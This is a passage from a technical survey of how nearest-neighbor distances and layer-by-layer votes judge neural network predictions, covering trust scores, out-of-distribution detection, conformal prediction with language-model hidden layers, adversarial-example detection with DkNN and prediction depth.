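### The trust score

Distances can also be used to judge the predictions of an unrelated classifier. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, define the trust score of a prediction as

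$$\xi(x)=\frac{\text{distance from }x\text{ to the nearest other class}}{\text{distance from }x\text{ to the predicted class}}.$$

A score below 1 means that another class is closer than the predicted one. Before measuring the distances, the method removes a chosen share of each class's examples from the regions where the class is sparsest, because a single outlier could otherwise make a class seem close.

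In the cat-and-dog example, with all six photographs kept, the trust score at (1, 2) is 2.00/1.00 = 2. At (10, 20), it falls to 18.97/17.89 = 1.06, while the softmax confidence rises from 0.73 to 0.99995. The trust score approaches 1 far from the data because the distances to all classes become nearly equal. But it is also 1 for a photograph halfway between a cat and a dog, so it does not distinguish unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones.

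Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the data, a classifier probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier (the one with the lowest possible error rate) when its trust score is high enough, and probably disagrees when the score is low enough. A prediction with a high trust score can still be wrong, because even the Bayes-optimal classifier makes errors where the classes overlap.

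On five small benchmark datasets, the trust score identified correct and incorrect predictions better than the classifier's own confidence did, whether the classifier was a neural network, a random forest or logistic regression. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the score gave little or no improvement, even when Jiang and colleagues measured distances in the networks' last layers. They describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative. In a separate test on small images of digits, the score's advantage shrank as the network became more accurate.

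Later methods change how the distances enter the score. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) combines an input's similarity to its nearest neighbors in every class with the classifier's output probabilities. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) uses a difference instead of a ratio, taking the neighbor distance to the closest class and subtracting the average distance to the other classes. A higher result makes the input more suspicious.

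The paper describes this difference as penalizing both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs. In the six-photograph example, however, the difference is −1.00 at (1, 2) and −1.09 at (10, 20), so the distant input looks slightly less suspicious. The difference between two distances can be small even when both distances are large.

### Distance to the k-th neighbor

A simpler detector ignores the labels and asks only how far away the neighbors are. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale the last hidden representation to length one and measure the Euclidean distance to the $k$-th nearest training example:

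$$r_k(x)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert,\qquad z=\frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}.$$

An input counts as unfamiliar if this distance exceeds a threshold, which they set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs. The threshold works much like a cutoff of 0.05 on a p-value. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) makes the link more explicit by letting the user choose the share of false alarms. But it sets the threshold using the same reference examples that serve as neighbors, instead of a separate calibration set. If the network also trained on those examples, the true share of false alarms could be higher than the user chose.

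The table gives the average share of unfamiliar images that each method wrongly accepted with the 95% threshold, so lower is better.

| Method | CIFAR-10 network | ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 57.7% | 67.0% |
| Neighbor distance, ordinary training | 29.2% | 54.7% |
| Neighbor distance, supervised contrastive training | 11.1% | 38.5% |

Both detectors in this table reject the same share of ordinary images, so their results are directly comparable, unlike those in the DkNN table. Neighbor distance was clearly better on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet with ordinary training, its advantage came almost entirely from one of the four test sets, pictures of textures, where it accepted 10.9% of images and softmax confidence accepted 68.0%. On the other three sets, which show plants, animals and scenes, neighbor distance accepted an average of 68.9%, slightly more than softmax confidence's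 66.6%.

Supervised contrastive training helped on both datasets. Part of the gain may come from longer training, since on CIFAR-10 the contrastive network went through the data 500 times and the ordinary one 100 times.

Scaling the representations to length one was essential. With the contrastive ImageNet network, it lowered the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted by 61 percentage points, which implies that the unscaled version detected almost none of them. Ordinary images tend to have longer representations than unfamiliar ones, so without scaling they can be farther from their neighbors. But scaling also hides some unfamiliar inputs. In the cat-and-dog example, (1, 2) and (10, 20) become the same point, so the detector cannot distinguish them.

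Storage is less of an obstacle than for DkNN. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet training images and reduced $k$ from 1,000 to 10, the contrastive network wrongly accepted 39.2% of unfamiliar images, compared with 38.5% using the full set.

Unfamiliar images are harder to detect when they resemble the known classes. The contrastive CIFAR-10 network wrongly accepted 38.8% of CIFAR-100 images, which show other kinds of animals and objects, compared with an average of 11.1% in the main test. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that many kinds of detectors that work on an already trained network often stop improving when the unfamiliar inputs are close in meaning to the known classes.

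### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

A familiar input can still be misclassified, so a good detector of unfamiliar inputs may not be good at finding errors. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested the two tasks separately. They applied 21 detectors to 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet in different ways, and used eight sets of unfamiliar images. The detectors included softmax confidence and the neighbor distance of Sun and colleagues, but not DkNN or DWAC.

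The table gives the chance that a detector ranks a random pair of images correctly, where 50% is no better than guessing. GRAM, the third detector, compares statistics of an image's representations, from early to late layers, with those of the training data.

| Detector | Unfamiliar or correctly classified | Unfamiliar or misclassified | Misclassified or correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
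| Neighbor distance | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

Softmax confidence was much better at finding errors, but it often failed to distinguish familiar images that the network had misclassified from unfamiliar ones. Neighbor distance separated those two groups better but gave only weak evidence about errors, and GRAM gave none. A system that has to detect both errors and unfamiliar images would therefore do better to report a distance and a softmax confidence separately than to rely on either one alone.

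No detector was best for every network. Which detector worked well depended strongly on how the network had been trained, and the interaction between detector and training method explained 21% of the variation in the results. SCALE, which adjusts the network's activations before scoring them, had the best average rank but did much worse with some networks. For networks with advanced training recipes, Krumpl and colleagues recommend methods based on distances or feature statistics, including neighbor distance, because these methods usually give more stable results.

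More accurate networks were not always better at detecting unfamiliar images. Average detection performance across the detectors rose with network accuracy up to the standard network's 76.2%, then declined slightly. Some training methods that raise accuracy also make the representations of ordinary and unfamiliar images overlap more.

### Conformal prediction with the hidden layers of language models

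Conformal prediction can use information from hidden layers without looking up any neighbors. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) have a language model answer a question many times, then use this approach to select a set of those answers meant to include a correct one.

Their score measures how much the question helps to predict an answer at each layer. They apply the model's output layer to the representation at layer $\ell$, which gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. They do this once with the question $x$ and once without it. For an answer $y$ with $T$ tokens, layer $\ell$ contributes

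$$I_\ell=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_\ell(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)}{p_\ell(y_t\mid y_{<t})}.$$

If the question raises the probability of a one-token answer from 0.02 to 0.5 at some layer, that layer contributes log 25, or about 3.2. The method adds up the contributions from all the layers, rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1 among the sampled answers, and averages each rescaled total with the share of samples that gave the same answer. The nonconformity score is one minus this average.

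Wang and colleagues calibrated the method on questions from one academic subject and tested it on another, using five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On average, the answer sets missed the correct answer 11.9% of the time and contained 1.80 answers. An earlier method based on the models' outputs missed it 14.4% of the time, and its sets averaged 2.17 answers. Smaller sets usually miss the correct answer more often, so the improvement in both figures suggests that the hidden layers add useful information. But half of the new score still comes from the outputs, because that half counts how often the model gave each answer.

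Calibration and test questions from different subjects are not exchangeable, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that the coverage guarantee holds in this test. Even with exchangeable questions, the method can only return answers that the model gave. Wang and colleagues assign an infinite nonconformity score to calibration questions with no correct sampled answer. If 15% of questions have no correct sampled answer, no useful guarantee is possible for an error rate below about 15%.

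*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) uses conformal prediction before a language model has written anything. It trains probes on the model's hidden representations of the input to predict a property of the coming output, such as the answer the model will reach after step-by-step reasoning. If the probe's label set is empty, the system makes no early prediction.

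## Neighbor evidence on inputs altered to fool the network

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network misclassify it. The change can be too small for a person to notice. For example, a network may classify an altered photograph of a cat as a dog, with a softmax confidence above 0.9, even though the photograph still looks like a cat.

Papernot and McDaniel expected neighbor votes to expose altered inputs. A small change to the pixels of a cat image should move the first layer's representation only slightly, so most of its neighbors there should still be cats. Later layers can enlarge the change until the representation lies among the dogs. The votes then conflict, and credibility is low because few calibration examples have so many votes against their own label. To avoid low credibility, an altered image would need neighbors from the wrong class in nearly every layer, which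 Papernot and McDaniel thought would usually require a visible change to what the image shows.

In *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, however, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024) found that clean and altered images already had different representations in the early layers of two CIFAR-10 networks. An image's representation can change without changing the labels of its nearest neighbors, so votes from different layers may still conflict. But the early votes are less reliable evidence of the true class than the argument suggests.

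### First tests

Papernot and McDaniel altered test images with three standard methods. The table gives the share that each classifier still labeled correctly.

| Method | MNIST, softmax | MNIST, DkNN | SVHN, softmax | SVHN, DkNN | Traffic signs, softmax | Traffic signs, DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 27.1% | 54.9% | 9.3% | 28.6% | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| Basic iterative | 0.7% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 17.9% | 6.5% | 13.6% |
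| Carlini–Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% | 4.7% | 80.5% | 3.0% | 74.5% |

On MNIST, the basic iterative and Carlini–Wagner images fooled the softmax equally often, but DkNN recovered the right label for 94.4% of the Carlini–Wagner images and only 16.8% of the basic iterative ones. Papernot and McDaniel's explanation is that fewer neighbors of the Carlini–Wagner images had the network's wrong label, so the true class could still win the vote. An attack's success against the softmax is therefore a poor predictor of its success against DkNN.

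They also counted the different labels among the 75 neighbors in each layer of the traffic-sign network. The count fell with depth for both clean and altered images, but in the early layers it was higher for altered images. This fits the idea that the alteration first makes an image ambiguous and later layers turn the ambiguity into an error. The count is a crude measure because it ignores how many neighbors have each label. If 70 neighbors show one sign and the other five each show a different sign, the count is six, while an almost even split between two signs gives a count of only two.

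Most of the altered traffic signs had a credibility below 0.5, but for two of the three methods, softmax confidence in the wrong class was often above 0.9. Up to about half of ordinary images can also have a credibility below 0.5, so this comparison doesn't show how many altered images a threshold would detect.

None of these images was made to fool the votes. In a separate test, Papernot and McDaniel altered images to fool DkNN itself and succeeded for 19.6% of the MNIST images and 70.0% of the SVHN images. The successful SVHN images they printed looked ambiguous or showed the wrong digit, which they took as evidence that DkNN is hard to fool without changing an image's meaning.

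### The 2019 re-examination

Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt the MNIST system and tested it with images altered to change the neighbors' votes more effectively than Papernot and McDaniel's had. When each pixel could change by at most 0.2, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), DkNN's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 17.4%. Papernot and McDaniel's test, repeated with the same limit, lowered accuracy only to 88.9%. With a limit of 0.3, the new test reduced accuracy to zero.

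Low credibility was still a useful warning. Credibility averaged 0.66 on clean images and 0.10 on the images that fooled DkNN under the 0.2 limit on alterations. But rejecting every image with credibility below 0.1 cut accuracy on clean images to 91.2%, counting rejections as errors, and 28% of the altered images still passed. With the larger alteration limit of 0.3, 43% passed. Sitawarin and Wagner did not try to maximize credibility, so an attack that did might get more images through.

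Credibility is a p-value, so up to about a tenth of ordinary images have a credibility below 0.1. Rejecting these images could lower accuracy on clean images by up to ten percentage points, even for a network that never made a mistake. The actual loss was 7.7 points. A threshold of 0.01 would limit the loss to about one point, but more altered images would pass.

Sitawarin and Wagner expected thresholds to be less attractive on SVHN and traffic signs, where more ordinary images have low credibility. The limit of about ten points applies to those datasets too, as long as the calibration and test images come from the same source. The greater danger there is probably that altered images pass more easily, because ordinary images already have many opposing votes.

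Even a modest loss matters when altered images are rare. If 100 of 10,000 incoming digits were altered, then at the rates found on MNIST the threshold would catch 72 of them. It would also reject at least 760 clean digits that DkNN had classified correctly, so fewer than one in eleven rejected images would be altered.

Sitawarin and Wagner nevertheless judged credibility to be a more robust way to detect altered images than softmax confidence. They also thought neighbor voting was still promising as a defense.

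### Reading the votes layer by layer

Sitawarin and Wagner printed the five nearest neighbors of one handwritten 6, and of altered versions of it, in each of the network's four layers. All 20 neighbors of the clean image were sixes. The altered versions' neighbors were generally still sixes in the first layer, but most were fives in the later layers, and almost all were fives in the last.

A user who saw only the last layer's neighbors would see several genuine fives, which would seem to strongly support the wrong answer. The same is true of the examples listed by DWAC and the Nadaraya-Watson head, which use only the last layer.

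Adding up the votes can also hide the warning. Suppose an altered cat photograph gets four votes for cat and one for dog in the first layer of the three-layer network, and five votes for dog in each of the other two. The label "dog" then has four votes against it. The ordinary cat photograph in the earlier example also had four votes against its label, three of them in a muddled first layer, so both photographs have a credibility of 0.25. Only the votes for each layer show that the altered photograph's neighbors changed from mostly cats to all dogs.

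Such a change shows that the layers disagree but not which one is right. Wang, Chen and Hero (2021), in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, ran a separate neighbor vote in each layer of a CIFAR-10 network. Deeper layers were more accurate on clean images but much less accurate on altered ones, so always trusting the early layers would cause new errors on clean images. When Wang and colleagues pooled two of the deeper layers, the vote classified only 0.06% of altered images correctly on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the images were made to fool the softmax, not the votes.

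*New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) cites a comparison in which DkNN detected altered images best using only the layer before the output, while three other detectors did best with all the hidden layers. If DkNN relied mainly on conflict between layers, it should also have done best with all of them. Its pooled count may make poor use of the early layers, where the neighbors' labels are often mixed even for clean images.

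One of those three detectors, NNIF, comes from *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (2019). It checks whether an input's nearest neighbors are also the training examples that most influenced the prediction, as estimated by influence functions. The method assumes that the two groups are related for ordinary inputs but not for altered ones. If so, neighbors are a less reliable guide to which training examples influenced the prediction for altered inputs than for ordinary ones.

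### Comparing detectors at the same cost

In *p-DkNN*, Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues (2022) set thresholds on softmax confidence and DkNN credibility so that both accepted nearly the same share of clean images, then counted how many altered images each accepted (fewer is better).

| Dataset | Clean images accepted | Fast gradient sign: softmax | DkNN | Projected gradient descent: softmax | DkNN | Aimed at hidden layers: softmax | DkNN |
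|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96% | 68.0% | 37.3% | 99.9% | 64.6% | 0.0% | 44.2% |
| Fashion MNIST | 91% | 93.3% | 67.2% | 100% | 69.3% | 47.1% | 71.6% |
| SVHN | 89–90% | 82.8% | 48.5% | 100% | 94.6% | 70.2% | 68.6% |
| Traffic signs | 90% | 48.9% | 41.7% | 100% | 85.0% | 36.2% | 51.6% |

DkNN accepted fewer of the images made with the two gradient methods, which target the network's output, than softmax confidence did. Softmax confidence did better on three of the four datasets when the images targeted the hidden layers. Dziedzic and colleagues note that targeting the hidden layers is not the best way to fool an ordinary softmax network, so the good softmax results there are weak evidence of robustness. DkNN's worst result was better than softmax confidence's worst result on every dataset, in line with Sitawarin and Wagner's view.

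DkNN's advantage can be too small to be useful. On SVHN, it accepted 94.6% of the projected-gradient images and 89.2% of the clean ones, so the altered images looked slightly more typical than the clean ones.

The same experiment included unaltered images unlike the training data, for which Papernot and McDaniel had compared only averages. With the MNIST network, softmax confidence accepted 20.0% of the NotMNIST letters and DkNN accepted 23.5%, although DkNN's average credibility on such letters had seemed much better. With the SVHN network, DkNN did clearly better on CIFAR-10 photographs, accepting 32.2% of them while softmax confidence accepted 52.1%.

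Papernot co-wrote this paper, which describes DkNN's uncertainty estimate as not statistically well-founded. That is rather harsh for ordinary inputs, given the conformal guarantee, but the guarantee does not cover altered inputs.

The replacement, p-DkNN, tests in each layer whether one class is significantly closer than the others, and gives later layers more weight. It accepted 51.8% of the projected-gradient images on MNIST and 92.9% on SVHN, a modest improvement. A strict version rejected 10% of ordinary MNIST images. Detectors trained on labeled examples of altered images did clearly better than p-DkNN, but they need examples of the alterations they are meant to catch.

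### Training the network to resist alteration

Adversarial training includes altered images, with their correct labels, in the network's training data. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, compared it with neighbor voting on MNIST. They measured the average change needed to cause an error, using the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.05 gives a distance of 1.4.

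| Classifier | Accuracy on clean images | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, softmax | 98.8% | 1.40 |
| Ordinary network, vote in one layer | 99.1% | 1.52 |
| Ordinary network, DkNN | 98.8% | 1.75 |
| Adversarially trained network, softmax | 96.5% | 2.83 |
| Adversarially trained network, DkNN | 97.7% | 2.46 |

DkNN made the ordinary network somewhat harder to fool, but adversarial training helped much more. Adding DkNN to the adversarially trained network regained some accuracy on clean images but lost some robustness. These distances are upper limits on the smallest change that fools each classifier, because a better search might find smaller ones. Sitawarin and Wagner had measured a distance of 2.10 for the one-layer vote with their earlier method, so a weaker test accounted for much of its apparent robustness.

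Sitawarin and Wagner had used a version of that earlier method in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* to compare nearest-neighbor votes from a single layer in seven kinds of network, all trained without adversarial training. The network trained to cluster each class had the highest accuracy on clean images, 99.4%, but was the easiest to fool. This agrees with Frosst and colleagues' finding that mixing the classes in hidden layers made DkNN's credibility more informative on altered images.

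The 2020 results for credibility were more encouraging. Fooling DkNN with a credibility of at least 0.275 took an average change of 3.39, nearly twice the change needed to fool it without that requirement. The changes were clearly visible and included features of the wrong digit. Sitawarin and Wagner wrote that credibility could be a good filter for this kind of alteration on MNIST, but warned that a better method of altering images might prove them wrong. In their 2019 test, they had limited the change to each pixel instead of the total distance. Those alterations usually spread over the whole image without noticeably changing its meaning, and some still passed the credibility threshold of 0.1.

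Wang and colleagues combined adversarial training with neighbor voting and added altered copies of the training images to the search. Accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images rose from 31.6% for an adversarially trained network alone to 50.5%. Accuracy on clean images fell to 78.4%, from 85.6% for that network and 92.2% for an ordinary one. Most of the gain remained without the altered copies. However, the test images had been altered to fool the network's output, so images altered to fool the vote might reduce the 50.5% considerably.

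### Recent uses and tests

*Digital Twin-Assisted Explainable AI for Robust Beam Prediction in mmWave MIMO Systems* (2025) applies DkNN credibility beyond images, to a network that chooses the direction of a radio beam from signal-strength readings. Low credibility is supposed to reveal when a jammer has distorted the readings. The evaluation alters readings with the fast gradient sign method, which is designed to change the network's output but not the neighbors' votes. The MNIST results suggest that such a test can make DkNN look much safer than it is.

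Newer detectors often learn what to look for in the hidden layers instead of counting neighbors. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, trained one on relationships between layers and tested it on images made to fool both the classifier and the detector at once. They focused mainly on reuse, because a detector built for one network's representations may fail on another's. Across three image datasets, adapting the old detector worked better overall than training a new one, except when very little data was available. DkNN has no detector to retrain, but a new network would require new stored representations for every training example and new calibration scores.

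## Following neighbor labels from layer to layer

DkNN adds up the votes from all layers, so its score doesn't show at which layer the neighbors began to favor the network's final class. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) summarized the layer-by-layer votes in a single number, the prediction depth, and used it to measure how difficult an input is for a network.

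### Prediction depth

The procedure takes a neighbor vote on the raw input, after each of a chosen series of layers, and after the softmax, with $k=30$ each time. Let $v_m(x)$ be the winning label after layer $m$, with $m=0$ for the raw input, and let $\hat y(x)$ be the network's own class. The prediction depth is

$$D(x)=\min\{\,l : v_m(x)=\hat y(x)\ \text{for every } m\ge l\,\}.$$

An input's depth is the earliest layer from which every vote matches the network's class. The definition doesn't use the true label, so wrong predictions have a depth too. An input has no depth if the vote after the softmax differs from the network's class, which happened for fewer than one input in 10,000.

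Suppose a network has six layers, counting the softmax as the sixth, and receives three photographs of cats.

| Photograph | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Network's class | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cat | dog | dog | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | 2 |
| Second cat | dog | dog | cat | cat | cat | dog | cat | cat | 6 |
| Third cat | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | 0 |

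The first two photographs differ only in layer 5, yet their depths are 2 and 6. Changing two neighbors can cause this: if the vote in layer 5 is 16 to 14 for cat, replacing two of the cats with dogs makes it 16 to 14 for dog. DkNN's pooled count would change by only two votes out of 210. A large depth can therefore mean that the votes were wrong until the end or that they changed briefly in one late layer.

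Baldock and colleagues mostly averaged an image's depth over many networks, which makes the depth more stable. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) treated nearly even votes in two-class tasks as invalid, so some inputs have no depth.

The depth also depends on where one takes the votes. Votes taken just before a ReLU were more accurate than those taken just after it, so Baldock and colleagues used the votes from before the ReLU. Changing $k$ from 30 to 10 or 3 made little difference to the votes' accuracy.

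### Depth, accuracy and confidence

Baldock and colleagues trained ResNet18, VGG16 and a multilayer perceptron, which has no convolutions, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion MNIST and SVHN. For each combination of architecture and dataset, they trained 250 networks, each on a random 90% of the training images, so every image was held out about 25 times. They trained another 25 on all the training images.

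With ResNet18, the average depth was smallest for Fashion MNIST, followed by SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which matches how hard these tasks seem. Images with a large depth in one network tended to have a large depth in others, especially when both networks were convolutional.

Predictions with a small depth were more often correct and more stable across training runs. Stability is the share of networks that choose the group's most common class. If 20 of 25 networks classify an image as a cat, the stability is 0.8. The lowest stability at a given depth fell roughly linearly as depth increased. The depth in one network also predicted how well 24 others agreed. But stable predictions can be wrong. When the most common class was wrong and the depth was small, most networks made the same mistake.

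Depth is also related to the output margin, the gap between the two highest class scores. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's average depth and the logarithm of its average margin was −0.70. Softmax confidence depends on the same gaps between scores, so it contains some of the same information as depth.

To test this relationship, Baldock and colleagues trained networks to have small margins. They used a hinge loss that is zero once the correct class has the highest score, so training does nothing to widen the gap between the scores after that. They also used a very small learning rate and computed each step from all 4,096 training images instead of a small batch. The task was to tell horses from deer.

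| Loss | Images per step | Accuracy | Average output margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 256 | 87.6% | 16 |
| Usual | All | 86.7% | 11 |
| Hinge | 256 | 83.9% | 0.06 |
| Hinge | All | 69.5% | 0.0002 |

Only the last network separated the classes so late that the votes became accurate just before the output. The hinge loss alone did not have this effect, even though it cut the margin from 16 to 0.06. The last network was also much less accurate, and its votes on held-out images were only slightly better than an untrained network's. The late separation may therefore be due to poor learning, and Baldock and colleagues acknowledge that many unknown factors could contribute.

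A small depth can also result from a shortcut. Murali and colleagues stacked two small images, such as a handwritten 0 or 1 above a coat or a dress. In training, each digit always appeared with the same garment. Digits are easier for a ResNet-18, with an average depth of 2.2 compared with 3.9 for the garments. The network classified 99.95% of validation images correctly. When Murali and colleagues blanked out the digit, its accuracy fell to 50.75%, about as good as guessing.

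When the top image was an airplane or an automobile, which had an average depth of 6.8, the network learned the garments instead and kept 98.95% accuracy without the top image. Murali and colleagues therefore recommend checking for a shortcut when many predictions have an unexpectedly small depth.

### Four kinds of example

The same image can have one depth when it is held out and another when it is in the training set. When it is held out, the depth measures how early the neighbors' votes match the network's guess. When it is in the training set, the network has trained on its label, and the depth measures how early the network groups it with other images of that label. Baldock and colleagues used the two depths to describe four extremes.

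| Depth when held out | Depth in training | Kind | Birds in CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Birds flying against a blue sky, which look like airplanes |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

When an easy image is held out, most votes go to the right class in every layer, and the majority grows from layer to layer. An image that looks like a different class has the same pattern, except that most votes go to the wrong class. The votes therefore don't show which of these two kinds a new, unlabeled image is.

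The other two kinds have less consistent votes. Images that are ambiguous unless the label is given start with a moderate share of votes for the right class, but the votes shift toward another class in later layers. Fully ambiguous images start with little support for any class and have a moderate majority for one class in later layers. That class is right for a sizable fraction of these images.

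These categories do not separate bad data from unusual data. Mislabeled images are grouped with correctly labeled ones that resemble another class, and images from rare subgroups are grouped with unclear photographs. Deleting all of these images to clean a dataset could therefore remove the examples a network needs to learn uncommon cases.

### The layer-4 result

For images that are ambiguous unless the label is given, neighbor votes in early layers can be more accurate than the network's final prediction. Baldock and colleagues selected the 100 CIFAR-10 images that best fit this description in their ResNet18 networks. The neighbor vote in layer 4 classified 98% of them correctly, compared with 25% for the full network.

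The selection criteria explain much of this gap. A low depth in training means that the early votes already match the network's class, which for a training image is usually its label. These images therefore tend to have early neighbors with the right label. If such an image also has a high depth when held out, the network's final class usually differs from that label, so the selection favors images that the early votes classify correctly and the network misclassifies.

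A new input has no training depth, because the network has never trained on it. Its ordinary depth can be measured, but a high value does not show whether the early votes are right, as for the ostriches, or unreliable, as for the unclear photographs. The 100 images are also only 0.2% of the dataset's 50,000, so correcting them would raise overall accuracy by about 0.15 percentage points. A practical test would fix a rule in advance, such as trusting layer 4 when the depth is high and the early majority is clear, and then count the errors the rule corrects and the errors it causes on new images.

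Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, tested a practical rule of this kind, using trained classifiers instead of neighbor votes. They attached six classifiers to the hidden layers of VGG-16, which classified 58.6% of images correctly on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. At least one of the six classifiers or the final output was right for 75% of the images, but choosing the right one each time would require knowing the correct label. Stopping at the first classifier whose confidence passed a threshold raised accuracy to only 60.4%.

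### Where errors arise

Papernot and McDaniel's argument for searching every layer implies that the neighbors' labels should change visibly from one layer to another whenever the network makes an error.

Many errors show no such change. Kaya and colleagues found that VGG-16 misclassified 41% of the Tiny ImageNet images. This included 16% of all images that an earlier classifier had labeled correctly and 25%, about three fifths of the errors, that every classifier had labeled incorrectly. The true share of errors that began with a correct internal prediction may be below two fifths, because with six classifiers some will be right by chance.

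For the images that look like a different class, neighbor votes also favor the wrong class from the earliest layers. DkNN handles these errors badly because it assigns high credibility when the votes in every layer agree, even if they agree on the wrong label.

*Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova, 2025) presents DifficultyEyes, a tool for examining such cases. For each image, it shows the votes, the neighbors and their distances in every layer. It also shows how often human annotators disagreed with the image's label and how mixed the labels are among the images closest to it in pixel values. Meng and colleagues used it with a VGG16 network that classified 89.93% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly.

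For one image of a truck without its cabin, the votes were for "ship" from very early layers. An airplane seen directly from the side, with its wings hard to see, was also classified as a ship. Its neighbors in the early layers were mostly airplanes photographed at an angle. Meng and colleagues suggest that the unusual viewpoint caused the error, but say such explanations need further tests. They have not yet evaluated the tool with users.

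In other cases, a layer turns a correct vote into a wrong one. Meng and colleagues found cat images that the network misclassified even though the votes in its inner layers were correct. Kaya and colleagues studied a network with a backdoor, which made it classify almost any image with a small white square in one corner as a dog. The fourth internal classifier was right on 87% of these images, the fifth on 76%, the sixth on 38% and the final output on 12%, so the predictions show roughly where the backdoor takes effect.

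Kaya and colleagues also measured how far the internal predictions differed from the final one. Only 5.5% of errors had less disagreement than the average correct prediction, whereas 24% had higher softmax confidence than that average. This suggests that disagreement between layers is the better warning sign, but the comparison doesn't show how many correct predictions each measure would reject. Font and colleagues did compare rankings of correct and wrong predictions, and found that layer-by-layer votes were only slightly better than softmax confidence.

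### Changing neighbors

Prediction depth records only which label wins. The neighbors themselves can change even when the label does not. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, measured how many neighbors two layers have in common:

$$\chi^{l,m}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\mathcal N^l(i)\cap\mathcal N^m(i)|}{k}.$$

Here $\mathcal N^l(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbors of image $i$ in layer $l$. If layers 3 and 4 share 24 of an image's 30 neighbors, that image contributes 0.8.

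Doimo and colleagues applied this to ResNet152, a network with 152 layers, using 90,000 ImageNet training images from 300 classes and $k=30$. The neighbors changed slowly through most of the network. Replacing half of them took about 20 layers in one block and 30 in the next, according to *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025). At layer 142, almost half changed in a single step.

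The average share of neighbors from the image's own class was 10% at layer 142, then rose to 72% by the output. Ten percent of 30 neighbors is three votes, which can still win if the other 27 are spread over many classes, but replacing one or two neighbors could change the result. In such a network, most images would probably have a depth close to the number of layers, so depth would do little to distinguish difficult images from easy ones. DkNN would also add up votes from more than a hundred layers in which most neighbors belong to other classes.

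Some of these early neighbors provide almost no information about the input. At layer 34, one image was among the 30 nearest neighbors of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. The most frequent neighbors were mostly simple patterns, such as dots or blobs on plain backgrounds. A vote among neighbors would count such an image's label for most photographs, whatever they showed.

In large language models, a text's nearest neighbors also change with depth. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared representations of 2,048 internet texts in 24 models. For one text about ice climbing, the ten nearest neighbors at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B did not overlap with the ten at layer 30. Many of the layer-10 neighbors ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Wolfram and Schein represented each text by its last token, which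 may explain why the endings mattered so much.

Seven of the ten neighbors found at layer 10 of Llama also appeared at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, so the neighbors were not random. Across all pairs of models, layers at similar relative depths shared more neighbors than other layers did.

The texts in this study had no class labels, so the result does not show that votes would change. A photograph of a cat could have ten cats as neighbors at layer 10 and ten different cats at layer 30, and its prediction depth would be the same as if the neighbors had never changed. But someone looking for the most similar examples would get a different list at each of those layers.

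### The hard decision layer

Studies of language models often decode an answer from each layer's representation instead of using neighbor votes. In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) used the tuned lens, which trains a small linear map for each layer to turn its representation into probabilities for the next token. They defined prediction depth as the first layer from which the final answer stays the most probable.

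In five models answering multiple-choice questions, right and wrong answers settled at similar layers. The correlation between settling at a later layer and being wrong ranged from −0.17 to 0.48, depending on the model and dataset, and was mostly below 0.3. Late settling is therefore a weak sign of error in these models.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, looked for a layer at which a model chooses its answer. They applied the model's own output layer to every hidden layer and ranked the four answer options by score. Let $\bar r_\ell$ be the average rank, at layer $\ell$, of the option that the model finally chooses. The hard decision layer is the one where this rank improves most:

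$$\ell^*=\arg\max_\ell\,(\bar r_{\ell-1}-\bar r_\ell).$$

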